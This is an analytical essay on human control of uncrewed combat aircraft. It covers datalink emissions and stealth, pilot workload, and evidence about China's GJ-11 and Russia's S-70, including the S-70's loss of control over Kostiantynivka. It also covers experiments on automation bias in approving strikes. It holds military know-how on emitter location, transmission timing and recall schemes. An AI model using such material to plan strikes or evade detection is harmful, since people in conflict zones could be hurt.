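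| Command aircraft | Air defence over a wide area | 300 km | 225 | Stronger side lobes from the uncrewed aircraft |
| Command centre, by low-orbit satellite | Planned attacks on supply routes | 550 km | About 750 | Side lobes reach the ground over a wide area |
| Controller with ground troops | Attacks close to those troops | 20 km | 1 | Beam points down at the front line |

The fighter has the shortest link to the uncrewed aircraft, but transmitting could compromise its stealth. A command aircraft's large radar already makes it easy to detect, so sending orders adds little risk. If that radar can track the target, the command aircraft can order a silent uncrewed aircraft to attack without making either aircraft much easier to detect. This advantage disappears when the uncrewed aircraft has to send a picture back over 300 km.

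CSIS would leave the hunt for mobile ground targets to the flight leader, because the situation changes too fast for a distant headquarters to manage. An operator most needs a picture when dealing with pop-up targets like these. CSIS also wants pilots to have "high-bandwidth, low-latency" communications, which is sensible for coping with surprises, but links of this kind are the hardest to hide.

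For planned attacks on supply routes, CSIS proposes mission profiles that the aircraft can carry out autonomously, and says humans will "still be in the loop, encoding rules of engagement". This uses "in the loop" loosely, because a person who writes rules before take-off has not approved a particular attack unless the rules name the target.

### How many attacks one pilot can approve

Kendall said in 2024 that the Air Force had originally imagined three to five collaborative aircraft per fighter and was by then "talking about bigger numbers". CSIS describes two F-35s with four uncrewed aircraft each, and elsewhere a single fighter with ten. It also warns that modern aircraft already give pilots more information than they can handle, and that badly designed uncrewed partners would add to their workload.

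Suppose a pilot needs 15 seconds to look at, check and answer a request, and each uncrewed aircraft sends one every two minutes. Four aircraft would then take up half of the pilot's time, and eight would leave no time for flying the fighter.

Requests are also likely to come in bunches. If five aircraft meet an enemy formation together and each asks to fire, a pilot who takes 15 seconds per request will answer the last one after 75 seconds. In that time, two jets flying towards each other at 250 metres a second each get 37.5 km closer. With ten aircraft, the last answer takes two and a half minutes. These figures are invented, but a pilot under fire could easily be slower.

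The pilot could approve several attacks with one decision and one short transmission, for example by ordering four aircraft to attack everything in an approaching formation. This is reasonable if the pilot has good evidence that the whole formation is hostile. But if the tracks come from different places and one is an airliner, the pilot has much less chance to notice it when approving all the attacks together.

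A second crew member could share the work, but the stealthy fighters have only one seat. D'Urso reports that the Air Force will initially pair collaborative aircraft only with the F-22 and is considering the F-35A, F-16, F-15E and F-15EX. The F-15E has a second crew member who could study the pictures while the pilot flies, but it also has a large radar echo, so it would have to stay further back and use a longer link.

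The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready collaborative aircraft by 2032, according to Stassis's report on the October flight. It has about 180 F-22s, so relying on them alone for control would mean almost three uncrewed aircraft per fighter, even if every F-22 were fit to fly.

Tablets were the first choice of cockpit interface, but TWZ reports doubts about how well they work in single-seat combat jets, where the pilot must look down and tap a screen while flying. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's research arm, said in 2024 that there were "a lot of opinions" within the Air Force about the right method. The reported F-22 flights don't show how many aircraft a pilot can manage, because the pilot directed only one in each flight.

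## China's GJ-11 and Russia's S-70 seen from outside

American announcements about collaborative aircraft usually mention whether a pilot or a ground operator gave the orders. Outsiders know much less about China's GJ-11 and Russia's S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter"), two stealthy flying-wing jets for attacking ground targets. Most of what they know comes from parades, official films, satellite pictures and state media, and, for the S-70, from wreckage in a Ukrainian town.

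### Sightings of the GJ-11

A GJ-11 prototype flew in 2013, and a stealthier version appeared in Beijing's National Day parade in 2019. TWZ's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows* reports that the aircraft in that parade and the one in the parade of 3 September 2025 were both mock-ups. According to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), the state newspaper's reporters saw a GJ-11 at the 2021 Zhuhai air show with two open weapons bays, each holding several guided bombs. Such a display shows what the aircraft is for, but not whether it has a working radio or software, since a mock-up needs neither.

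Satellite pictures are better evidence that real aircraft exist. They show two GJ-11s at Malan, a test base in Xinjiang, in July 2024. *China’s Stealth Sharp Sword Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles Deployed To Operational Airbase*, published by TWZ, reports three more at Shigatse in Tibet, near the Indian border, from 6 August to 5 September 2025. They were there when the mock-up was paraded through Beijing. A month at a working air base suggests at least an operational trial, but satellite pictures can't show whether an operator at Shigatse, a distant headquarters or stored instructions controlled the flights.

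On 11 November 2025 the Chinese air force released an anniversary film with the first official footage of a real GJ-11 in flight. Global Times took the film as confirmation that the aircraft had entered service, but TWZ did not think it was enough proof.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger. According to Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026), the GJ-21, a naval version, took off from and landed on the amphibious assault ship *Sichuan* in late October. On 9 November Chinese state television reported the GJ-11's first attack with a live weapon. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, adds that Beijing was promoting the GJ-11's teamwork with J-16 and J-20 fighters.

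### The formation in the 2025 film

The film shows the GJ-11 flying with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D, a crewed jet for electronic warfare. CGTN's *PLA Air Force unveils GJ-11 stealth drone in 76th anniversary film* (2025) describes the companions as two J-20s, so Chinese state media disagree about the formation. On the film's soundtrack, a controller on the ground or in a radar aircraft tells the J-20 pilot that the drone has arrived at "position 6". The pilot replies that cooperation with it is established.

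The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) points out that the clip shows only formation flying and that it is unclear whether the drone was flying itself or following commands from the ground. In one shot the GJ-11 is in front. The simplest way to film that would be for the drone to follow a programmed route while the two pilots held formation with it by eye, which requires no link between the aircraft.

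Other outlets went further. Wei's *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone working with crewed J-20* describes the drone as "linked to" the fighter, and Asia Times infers a secure datalink from the radio exchanges. But those exchanges are voice conversations between people. If the J-20 had been receiving the drone's position by datalink, the pilot would hardly have needed a controller to report it, although crews often confirm such information aloud. The film's editors may also have added the dialogue afterwards.

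### The operators in the cabin

In November 2026, state television interviewed Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, two of the operators who took part in the live attack. According to Global Times, operators control the whole flight from a command cabin, and their training sessions typically last more than six hours. A transport aircraft can carry the entire cabin to the front.

Shi described the attack in CCTV News's *攻击-11首次实弹攻击，首发命中！细节揭秘* (2026). Cloud hid the target, and she thought for a while that the aircraft would have to land with its weapon still on board. After the aircraft circled again, they found the target, fired and hit it.

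This account is better evidence about control than the formation flight is. The people in the cabin knew during the flight that cloud was in the way, so the aircraft was almost certainly sending them pictures or at least reports. They also expected to bring the weapon home if they couldn't find the target, as F-117 pilots did in 1991. Shi doesn't say who gave permission to fire, or whether she or the software recognised the target.

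The attack would have been hard to repeat under emissions control. At 250 metres a second, the aircraft would take just over four minutes to fly a circle with a radius of 10 km. If it sent video throughout, an emitter-locating system that updated every five seconds could fix its position about 50 times, provided the signal reached enough receivers.

The cabin's location also matters because the horizon limits a direct link between a ground mast and a high-flying GJ-11 to about 425 km. The military commentator Zhang Xuefeng says the GJ-11 can reach targets along the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Taiwan is well within 425 km of the Chinese mainland, but Okinawa is farther away. To supervise an attack on Okinawa, operators on the mainland would need a satellite or a relay aircraft, or would have to hand the drone over to someone closer.

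### The two-seat J-20 as controller

The obvious candidate is the J-20S, a two-seat version of the J-20. In *中國全球首款雙座隱身戰機殲-20S擬指揮無人僚機改寫空戰*, an article for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, Wu (2026) summarises how Chinese state media say it would work. The pilot in front would fly and fight, while the person behind would supervise several drones, giving them mission-level orders rather than steering them. The drones would fly ahead or to the side as scouts, decoys, jammers or bombers.

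This makes sense because it spares the pilot extra work and keeps orders short. A stealthy controller could also follow the drone into defended airspace, where a radar aircraft could not. TWZ has long considered the two-seat J-20 an ideal drone controller.

However, the picture that people often cite as evidence comes from an animation, which the Chinese military channel CCTV-7 showed in October 2022. It shows a two-seat J-20S with three GJ-11s. The Aviationist notes that the two types had appeared together only in graphics before the 2025 film, and the J-20 in that film has one seat. The article's caption for the 2022 image implies that the film proves single-seat J-20s can control drones too, which is a stronger claim than its text supports.

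A rear seat is also useful for other work. Wu lists managing intelligence and coordinating target information among the second crew member's duties. Wu also cautions that the aircraft's effectiveness will depend on its datalinks and on how much the drones can do by themselves. China probably intends the J-20S to direct GJ-11s, but the only weapon release that operators have publicly described involved a cabin on the ground.

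Chinese commentators are fairly modest about what exists now. Song Zhongping told Global Times that crewed aircraft may control drones that attack or scout farther ahead, or may fly with drones whose AI is advanced enough to make them genuine wingmen. Song thinks these wingmen are still in development and "not yet a reality". In CCTV News's *飞得远、打得准、突防强，攻击‑11能承担哪些特殊作战任务？* (2026), Zhang expects a stealth fighter to clear the way and then direct the GJ-11 to its target. Neither sets out official policy, though state media chose to publish their views.

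Zhang also considers the GJ-11 well suited to destroying mobile missile launchers deep inside defended airspace. These launchers are typical pop-up targets, the kind an operator most needs a picture of. Zhang explains that an infrared sensor under the nose can find targets and guide the weapons to them, but does not say who would look at the sensor's picture before the aircraft fired.

### Stealth without a word about transmissions

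Chinese commentators attribute the GJ-11's stealth to its shape and materials, which do not hide a datalink's radio signals. Song mentions the air intake on top of the fuselage, the treated exhaust nozzle and the radar-absorbing coating, and state television adds the internal weapons bay.

China builds emitter-locating systems, so its engineers must know that transmissions can reveal an aircraft's position. They may have given the GJ-11 an excellent narrow-beam link, and they would have little reason to publicize it. Satam (2026), in *Our Best Look Yet at China’s GJ-11 UCAV*, warns that even the coating's composition can't be determined from the footage. The width of a radio beam is even harder to determine, because video doesn't record radio waves.

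The GJ-11's infrared sensor emits nothing while it searches, but Zhang says such sensors typically include a laser, which could mark a target for a laser-guided bomb. A vehicle with a laser-warning receiver might detect the beam, but the bomb would probably already be falling by then.

The J-16D's presence in the formation suggests that the aircraft would not maintain radio silence for long during an attack. Song called the three aircraft a perfect combination for breaking through enemy defences. The J-16D's jamming might mask the drone's datalink, but it would also alert the defender to the attack. In such an attack the GJ-11 might transmit freely, and radio silence would matter mostly on the way in.

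### The S-70 over Kostiantynivka

The S-70 first flew on 3 August 2019. On 27 September, it flew for more than half an hour with a Su-57, Russia's stealth fighter. The Russian defence ministry said that the drone flew automatically, and that the pair were practising how it could extend the fighter's radar coverage and help it choose targets from outside the reach of air defences. That role requires the drone to transmit what it finds to the fighter.

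On 5 October 2024 an S-70 crashed near Kostiantynivka, in Ukrainian-held territory in eastern Ukraine. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) describes footage of two condensation trails, one behind the other, and a third streak that leaves the rear aircraft and hits the one in front.

The first reports misidentified the downed S-70. A local Ukrainian official said that Ukraine had shot down a Russian bomber, according to ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*. Overt Defense's *Prototype Russian S-70 Stealthy Drone Crashes In Eastern Ukraine* (2024) recounts that others, relying on early photographs of the wreckage, called it a Su-25, a crewed attack aircraft, until videos showed otherwise. Most accounts say a Su-57 shot it down, but Janes could not confirm the attacker's type from the video.

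Ukrainian soldiers reached the wreck and recovered parts of it. The Independent reported that Russia then fired an Iskander ballistic missile at the site, apparently to destroy the rest.

### What the wreckage showed

The most useful find was the remains of a bomb, which EurAsian Times' *Russia’s 1st “Stealth” Aircraft Shot Down* identifies as a UMPB D-30SN, a satellite-guided glide bomb with a reported range of 50 to 90 km. Unnamed Russian officials had told Russian news channels that the S-70 was on a test flight. The bomb suggests a combat mission, but the flight could have been both, since an air force may well test a new bomber in combat.

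The S-70 could have dropped the bomb on coordinates that people chose before take-off, without sending anyone a picture. It could equally have dropped it on the command of an operator watching live video.

The S-70 crashed 15 to 20 km from the front line, much less than the bomb's range, so it could have attacked targets near the front without flying over Ukrainian territory. This makes a loss of control more likely, but the evidence is weak because the Russians might have wanted to hit something farther inside Ukraine or test the aircraft's stealth.

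In the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*, Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi hoped the wreck would reveal whether the S-70 found targets with its own radar or relied on coordinates entered beforehand. He also thought its round engine nozzle and many rivets would show up on radar. If he is right, radio silence would have protected this S-70 much less than it would a stealthier aircraft.

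### Why the cause is uncertain

RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) treats the S-70's loss of control as fact but the reason for it as speculation. The Russian defence ministry had not officially commented when Janes reported on the crash. The competing explanations come from unnamed officials, early press reports and allegedly intercepted radio messages.

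| Explanation | Where it appears | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A malfunction, after which the escort shot the drone down for safety | Unnamed Russian officials, in Janes | Doesn't identify what failed |
| A malfunction that cut contact with the ground operator | Euromaidan Press | Relies partly on unverified intercepts |
| Ukrainian jamming | The Independent | Reported only as a possibility |
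| A faulty datalink that caused the Russians to misidentify the drone | DefenseMirror | The escort seems to have been following it closely |
| A missile from a Ukrainian Su-27 | DefenseMirror | Hard to reconcile with two aircraft flying in line |

The intercepts, if genuine, are the most detailed evidence. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims of advanced drone* repeats a Defence Blog report that ground commanders told the Su-57 pilot to try to disrupt the drone's flight, and suggested using the fighter's wing to push it off course, before they decided on a missile. That sequence would rule out mistaken identity, but it would not show whether the drone had a fault or was jammed, because the commanders may not have known the cause either.

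DefenseMirror's *Russian S-70 “Okhotnik” Heavy Stealth Drone Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2024) appeared on the day of the crash, when it was unclear even who had shot the drone down, so its two accounts of what happened deserve less weight than later ones.

None of these explanations involves radio silence, but the videos don't rule it out. If the Russians had ordered the S-70 to stop transmitting as it neared the front and its receiver had then failed, the drone would have flown on without answering, as it would have after a jammed link or a computer fault. Several causes may also have combined. For example, jamming might have broken the link, and a programming error might then have kept the drone from turning back.

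Investigators would want the drone's record of its last commands, a list of the Ukrainian jammers operating nearby, and the data the Russian ground station received. Ukraine may have the first two and Russia has the third, so neither side is likely to settle the question in public.

### Lost-link behaviour near the front

An uncrewed aircraft that loses contact would normally circle and then fly home. The S-70 evidently didn't get home, but it may still have been programmed to do so. At 250 metres a second, a drone that waits two minutes before treating its link as lost covers 30 km. If it was 14 km from the front and flying towards it when contact ended, it would be 16 km past the front before it began to turn. A satellite navigation error can also make a drone fly the wrong way while following its instructions for going home.

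The S-70's controllers seem to have known that something was wrong. A fault is much harder to detect in a drone under radio silence, because hearing nothing from it is normal. Its operators can recognise a fault only if they see the drone leave its route, and a good stealth design makes it difficult for their own radars to follow it. An escort can watch it by eye, as the crewed jet apparently did over Kostiantynivka, but then a pilot has to go wherever the drone goes.

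The escort's missile ended the S-70's flight, as a flight termination system would on a test range. Perhaps the S-70 had no such system, or its receiver had stopped working. Engineers could program an aircraft to destroy itself, without radio contact, when it strays outside a permitted area, but a navigation error might then destroy a healthy aircraft.

The crash also came at a bad time for the programme. Frontliner's *The downed Russian Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik-B drone in Ukraine debunked its developers’* reports that the head of Rostec, the state arms conglomerate, had announced the start of series production in early 2023. A Russian commentator later gave the date as the second half of 2024. In November 2025 TWZ still counted Russia among the countries putting more resources into flying-wing combat drones. That suggests continued interest but doesn't show that the S-70 has reached series production,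 and its status in 2026 is unclear.

### Official positions and visible hardware

In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China described unacceptable weapons as having, among other features, no human control at any stage of the task and no means of stopping them once they start. The GJ-11 that Shi and Fu helped to operate doesn't fit that description, and neither would a GJ-11 that attacked in radio silence, as long as people had chosen its target and could still call it back. Russia has argued in the talks that people should keep control of such weapons but that each state should decide how. Under that position, Russia could require approval for every S-70 attack or treat a programmed mission as enough control.

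Neither position is specific enough for outsiders to check against a photograph. The size of a visible antenna is a clue to the width of its beam, and a bulge in the right place might house a satellite link. But even a complete list of the antennas would show only that an operator could be in contact with the aircraft. Whether the aircraft has to wait for that operator's permission depends on its software and its orders, and the air force could change both quickly without visibly altering the aircraft.

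## Breaking radio silence to ask permission to fire

At the Farnborough air show in July 2016, BAE Systems used three screens to show visitors an imaginary mission by an uncrewed combat aircraft. According to AIN, the aircraft takes off, sends its ground station a burst of status data, refuels from a crewed tanker and then goes silent. It detects surface-to-air missile sites and compares their positions with data it has received from an E-3 radar aircraft. Then it contacts the ground station again so that the mission commander can review the target and permit the attack. Destroying the sites should clear the way for Typhoon fighters carrying heavier weapons.

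The aircraft sensibly sends its routine status report early, before it reaches the defences. But it asks permission to fire when it is within sensor range of the missile sites, about the worst place to transmit. AIN's account doesn't mention which link it would use, how long the commander would take or what would happen if nobody answered. Drew Steele of BAE, who previewed the display, said the scenarios were open to debate, including whether the leader of the Typhoons might take control instead.

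An earlier BAE Systems fact sheet on Taranis said that a ground crew would control the aircraft "at all times". In the 2016 scenario, the commander must still approve firing, but the aircraft is no longer under continuous control.

### Eighty seconds

Suppose the aircraft's camera finds a missile launcher 40 km ahead, and the aircraft must release a glide bomb or turn away at 20 km, before the launcher's radar can detect it. At 250 metres a second, it reaches that point in 80 seconds.

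The aircraft sends a 100-kilobyte picture at 1 Mbit/s, which takes 0.8 seconds, and flies 200 metres in that time. It flies another 15 km while the commander studies the picture for a minute. The answer reaches the aircraft about 25 km from the launcher, with 19 seconds to spare, and the aircraft can receive it without transmitting.

| Request | Answer arrives after | Distance to launcher | Time to spare |
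|---|---|---|---|
| One picture at 1 Mbit/s | 61 s | 24.8 km | 19 s |
| One picture at 200 kbit/s | 64 s | 24 km | 16 s |
| One picture at 10 kbit/s | 140 s | 5 km | None, 60 s late |
| Two pictures at 1 Mbit/s, with 30 s to study the second | 92 s | 17.1 km | None, 12 s late |

At 10 kbit/s, the aircraft reaches the 20 km line just as the commander starts looking at the picture. Compressing the picture to a tenth of its size would get the answer back 12 seconds before the limit, but the commander would see less detail.

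A second picture takes more time and requires the aircraft to transmit again, although it can receive the commander's request in silence. If the defender locates both bursts, about a minute apart, it can work out the aircraft's course and speed as well as its position.

When an answer is late, the aircraft has to turn away and perhaps circle. A circle with a radius of 5 km takes about two minutes and exposes the aircraft's sides and tail to the radar. On a stealth aircraft, these usually return a larger echo than the front.

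If no answer comes, the commander may still be deciding, the picture may not have arrived, or a jammer may have blocked the reply. Finding out which would require the aircraft to transmit again. The safe rule is to treat no answer as a refusal. If the aircraft attacks when it receives no answer, the commander has only a veto, which won't work if the aircraft's receiver is broken.

Allowing a minute for review also assumes that the commander is ready when the picture arrives. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) describes three causes of delay: operators need time to switch their attention to a different aircraft, several aircraft may need attention at once, and operators lose track of what is happening. Including these delays cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could control by up to 67%, and loss of awareness was the main cause of the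 reduction. A commander who has received nothing from an aircraft for an hour is especially likely to have lost track of it. Taking twenty seconds to work out which aircraft is calling, and from where, would use up all the spare time.

If the defender notices the burst, it has 80 seconds' warning. In that time the aircraft will fly 20 km from where it transmitted, but the defender can guess that it is heading for the launcher. If the launcher is packed and ready to move, its crew could drive it almost 900 metres in those 80 seconds at 40 km/h, so a bomb aimed at the original coordinates would miss.

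### Other ways to ask

The aircraft could transmit from somewhere else, send less, or not transmit at all. Each changes both what the operator knows and what the enemy might detect.

| Method | What the operator knows | What the enemy might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Call from near the target | What the target looks like now | A burst close to the defences |
| Withdraw, then call | What the target looked like minutes ago | A burst from farther away |
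| Send through a relay | What the target looks like now | The aircraft's burst and the relay's |
| Send text | What the software thinks the target is | A much shorter burst |
| Ask early, release later | What the target looked like from a distance | A burst from farther away |
| Cancel by one-way broadcast | Only what other sources report | The broadcast, but nothing from the aircraft |

Withdrawing gives the commander time to think. If the aircraft withdraws 100 km to send the picture, the commander has nearly seven minutes to study it while the aircraft flies back to the target. But when it arrives, the picture is more than 13 minutes old, and a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be almost 9 km away. The aircraft also has to enter the defended area twice. This method is therefore better suited to a radar in a concrete shelter than to a mobile launcher.

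A relay lets the aircraft use a shorter link. Mobility Engineering Technology's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, which promotes General Atomics' products, describes a column of aircraft many miles long, with uncrewed aircraft in front and crewed fighters and patrol aircraft behind. The aircraft in front "burst-transmit only when necessary", and one at the back can relay data by satellite. A fighter pilot or another human commander authorises any use of weapons.

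However, the aircraft in this column use signals "beamed in all directions" when satellite links fail. These signals help against jamming but make the aircraft easier to locate. The uncrewed aircraft also alert people only when they detect particular military units under preset conditions. This reduces transmissions, but nobody reviews what the software does not report.

The person giving permission could also be in a nearby fighter. British researchers tried this long before the recent American flights. *QinetiQ successfully demonstrates UAV autonomy* (2007) describes a Tornado pilot directing four aircraft in a simulated attack on a moving target. Three were simulated, and the fourth was a BAC 1-11 airliner with a safety crew on board. The software organised the group and aimed the weapons, while the pilot kept the final decision to fire. The account doesn't include how long the pilot took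 or mention any limit on transmissions.

A text message, which takes about a thousandth as long to send as the picture, might give the coordinates of a suspected missile launcher and the software's confidence in that identification. The operator would then approve an attack based on the software's description, without seeing the target. This could be reasonable in BAE's scenario, because the E-3's data provide separate evidence that a missile site is there. If the software reports a launcher that no other sensor has detected, the operator has nothing to check the text against and should insist on a picture.

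Asking from 100 km away instead of 40 km would give the aircraft more than five minutes before it reached the 20 km line. But with the same camera, the launcher would cover only 16% as many pixels, so the commander might be unable to identify it. The commander also wouldn't see any changes after approving the attack. The approval could include conditions, such as expiring after six minutes and requiring the aircraft to hold fire if the launcher moves or people appear nearby. Software would have to check those conditions during radio silence. Without an expiry time, the approval could still apply after the scene had changed considerably.

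### Cancelling an attack by broadcast

A silent aircraft can receive an order to stop, because obeying one takes only a receiver. FlightGlobal's *Taranis developers reveal test flight specifics* gives the nearest published example. In autonomous mode, Taranis flies around until it has finished its task or someone tells it to return to base. However, Taranis was also sending data to its crew during the tests.

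With a one-way recall, the aircraft could either attack unless it received a cancellation or attack only while it kept receiving permission. In the second design, for example, a satellite might broadcast a coded permission every ten seconds, and the aircraft might stop the attack if the latest one was more than 30 seconds old. At 250 metres a second, the aircraft would fly 7.5 km in 30 seconds.

The difference matters when the enemy jams the receiver. An aircraft waiting for a cancellation would attack even if a person had tried to stop it. An aircraft that needed fresh permission would hold fire, so the enemy could protect the launcher by jamming. A commander worried about hitting civilians should prefer to require fresh permission, while one who considers the target vital may be tempted to let the attack proceed unless cancelled.

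The broadcasts should follow the same schedule whether or not an attack is under way. Otherwise they could warn the enemy, much as the routine messages about B-52 flights did in Vietnam.

A recall also has to arrive in time. A bomb that glides 20 km at 250 metres a second takes 80 seconds to reach the target after release, and a recall can stop it during that time only if the bomb has its own receiver. The sender won't get an acknowledgement, and may not know whether the recall worked until it's clear whether the bomb exploded.

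A bigger weakness is that the person may not know of a reason to cancel. A headquarters could stop an attack after a ceasefire or a warning from another aircraft, but not because of something only the attacking aircraft can see.

### Experiments on consent and veto

Officials say a human is "in the loop" if the human must approve an action and "on the loop" if the human can only veto it. Researchers call roughly the same arrangements *management by consent* and *management by exception*, respectively.

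Ruff and colleagues compared these arrangements in 2002 and 2004, with operators supervising up to four simulated aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that management by consent had significant advantages over manual control, but the results for management by exception were mixed. In the first study, operators performed best and understood the situation best under consent, but the later study found no difference.

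Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment in which 12 students and military personnel each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. They assigned three people to each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Everyone completed one session with 7 unexpected events and one with 13.

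Operators occasionally received a chat message that a target had been removed from the orders. They wrongly destroyed seven such targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. Each operator had about three chances to make this mistake in the busy sessions and two in the quiet ones, so the error rates were roughly 19% and 4%. These mistakes are relevant to one-way recall because the cancellation had reached the operator's screen but the operator still released the weapon, so a perfect radio link to the aircraft wouldn't have helped.

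Cummings and Mitchell suggest that people with the veto system suffered from automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer without checking it. These operators had fewer tasks than the others and more time to watch the screens, yet they wrongly destroyed more targets than those at the two middle levels of automation. The evidence is weak, because the differences in wrong attacks between levels were not statistically significant. Operators with the least computer support also made more of these errors than the two middle groups, and automation bias is unlikely to explain theirs.

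Their results don't really contradict Ruff's finding about consent either. The level they likened to consent, which had the worst scores, warned operators of busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Operators used it to request many delays, which added to their workload. That is quite different from a computer finding a target and asking whether to fire.

In an earlier project, described in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering students to choose which Tomahawk missile in flight to redirect to a new target. After about an hour and a half of training, the students made one decision with a computer's recommendations and one without, using a printed table. For half the students, extra intelligence that the computer didn't have made its top recommendation wrong.

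The recommendations made the students significantly faster but not more accurate overall. Students who received a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those who received a correct one (p = 0.024). They also took no longer to decide, which suggests that many didn't notice the conflict. The p-value may be unreliable, because it comes from a test for paired answers from the same people, whereas different students seem to have received the right and wrong recommendations. The designers were still worried enough by the result to have the computer list the missiles that could reach the target without recommending one.

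### Newer studies of wrong advice

The recent experiments more closely resemble checking a target picture. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

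When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The study tentatively attributes the difference to military education and experience with AI. But the cadets were already better at the task, answering 77% correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the public. The analysis adjusts for that, though the groups could still differ in other ways.

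The cadets also had the protection of committing to an answer before they received the advice, which an operator approving an attack might lack. If an aircraft sends a picture with a red box labelled "missile launcher", the operator sees the software's answer first.

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), Baker, Hinton and colleagues tested something much closer to that red box. Seventeen people watched a virtual drone flight and had 2.5 seconds to classify each object, while a coloured marker showed an AI's classification. With an instant marker, participants were right 87.1% of the time when the AI was right but only 50.2% when it was wrong. With a delayed marker, the figures were 90.3% and 61.1%.

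The delay may have helped people form their own opinion first, as Baker and colleagues argue. But the slower AI was also more accurate, so people may have treated its advice differently for that reason.

Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem. Baker and colleagues combined individual answers into simulated teams of eight. When the AI was wrong, these teams reached 100% accuracy with the delayed marker but 74% with the instant one, because too many members made the same mistake. Two officers approving an attack from the same labelled picture could also make the same mistake.

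Operators also need to feel able to refuse. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone and had up to seven seconds to choose an action in an emergency. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and they could also reject them all. Those with a single option made better decisions, because the AI had removed the bad choices, but they felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Participants rejected every option in under 2% of decisions.

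That low figure probably exaggerates how reluctant a commander would be to refuse an attack. Rejecting every action couldn't save the delivery drone, whereas refusing permission to bomb usually leaves things as they are. A commander might still hesitate to refuse if the launcher was threatening friendly aircraft.

Most of these participants were students or members of the public with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Experienced targeting officers may therefore be less prone to it. But CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that badly designed interfaces contribute to the bias even in highly trained pilots, so training alone isn't enough.

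### Whether one picture is enough

A minute is much longer than the 2.5 to 10 seconds that people had in the recent experiments, and is probably enough for a trained officer to recognise a missile launcher in a clear picture. Time is a more serious problem for the other checks an officer should make, such as what the nearby buildings are, whether civilians are around and whether friendly troops have moved into the area. Much of that information is not in the picture. Staff could gather some of it before the request, but only if they know roughly where the aircraft will be searching.

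A commander can therefore make a real judgment about what the target is from one picture, but a judgment about whether the attack should go ahead is much less convincing unless the commander already knows the area and has other current information about it.

The display could make the commander's judgment more independent by hiding the software's label until the commander has said what the picture contains. If this step took ten seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would cover 2.5 km, and the aircraft in the example would have enough distance to spare if the link were fast. The commander would also need an obvious way to refuse, with no extra forms to fill in.

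Very accurate software could make it harder for commanders to keep checking requests carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A commander who has approved 200 correct requests in a row is likely to look less carefully at the next one.

An air force could use a simulator to test how well commanders catch the software's mistakes. It could show them, say, 180 pictures of real launchers and 20 of lorries, school buses and decoys, all labelled "missile launcher", and give them only as long to decide as a real aircraft could. If they approved 18 of the 20 false requests, their approval would add very little to the software's decision. If they rejected 18 and still approved most of the real launchers, the air force would have a good reason to accept the risk of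 transmitting the picture.

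## Making the human decision before take-off

An aircraft doesn't need to send anyone a target picture if people have already decided on the attack. They can study the target for days with no enemy listening, and the aircraft can then carry out their decision without transmitting. Navies have used cruise missiles this way for decades. A Tomahawk that flies 1,600 km at 245 metres a second is in the air for about an hour and fifty minutes, and versions built before 2004 had no link for redirecting them in flight. A person entered the coordinates, so few people would say that such a missile chose its own target.

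An uncrewed aircraft that drops a bomb on approved coordinates and flies home is, for this purpose, a reusable cruise missile. It can also carry several bombs, circle over an area and look at the ground with a camera, so the comparison holds only as long as its software doesn't use those abilities to pick targets.

### From target list to approval

Planning starts with the choice of target. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on targeting, which warns that carelessness can have "negative strategic repercussions". The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a mistake of this kind.

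Analysts can spend weeks checking a building's position, but a mobile launcher's position goes out of date in minutes. At 40 km/h, a launcher could be anywhere within 10 km of its last known position after a quarter of an hour, an area of about 310 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 5,000 square kilometres. Hills and a lack of roads reduce these areas, but they still grow roughly with the square of the time.

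Lawyers then check that the target is a military objective. This is easier for the launcher, which is a weapon and so remains a military objective wherever it moves. An office building usually becomes one only through its use. Legal advice given on Monday, when the building houses an enemy headquarters, is wrong by Wednesday if the headquarters has moved out and families have moved in.

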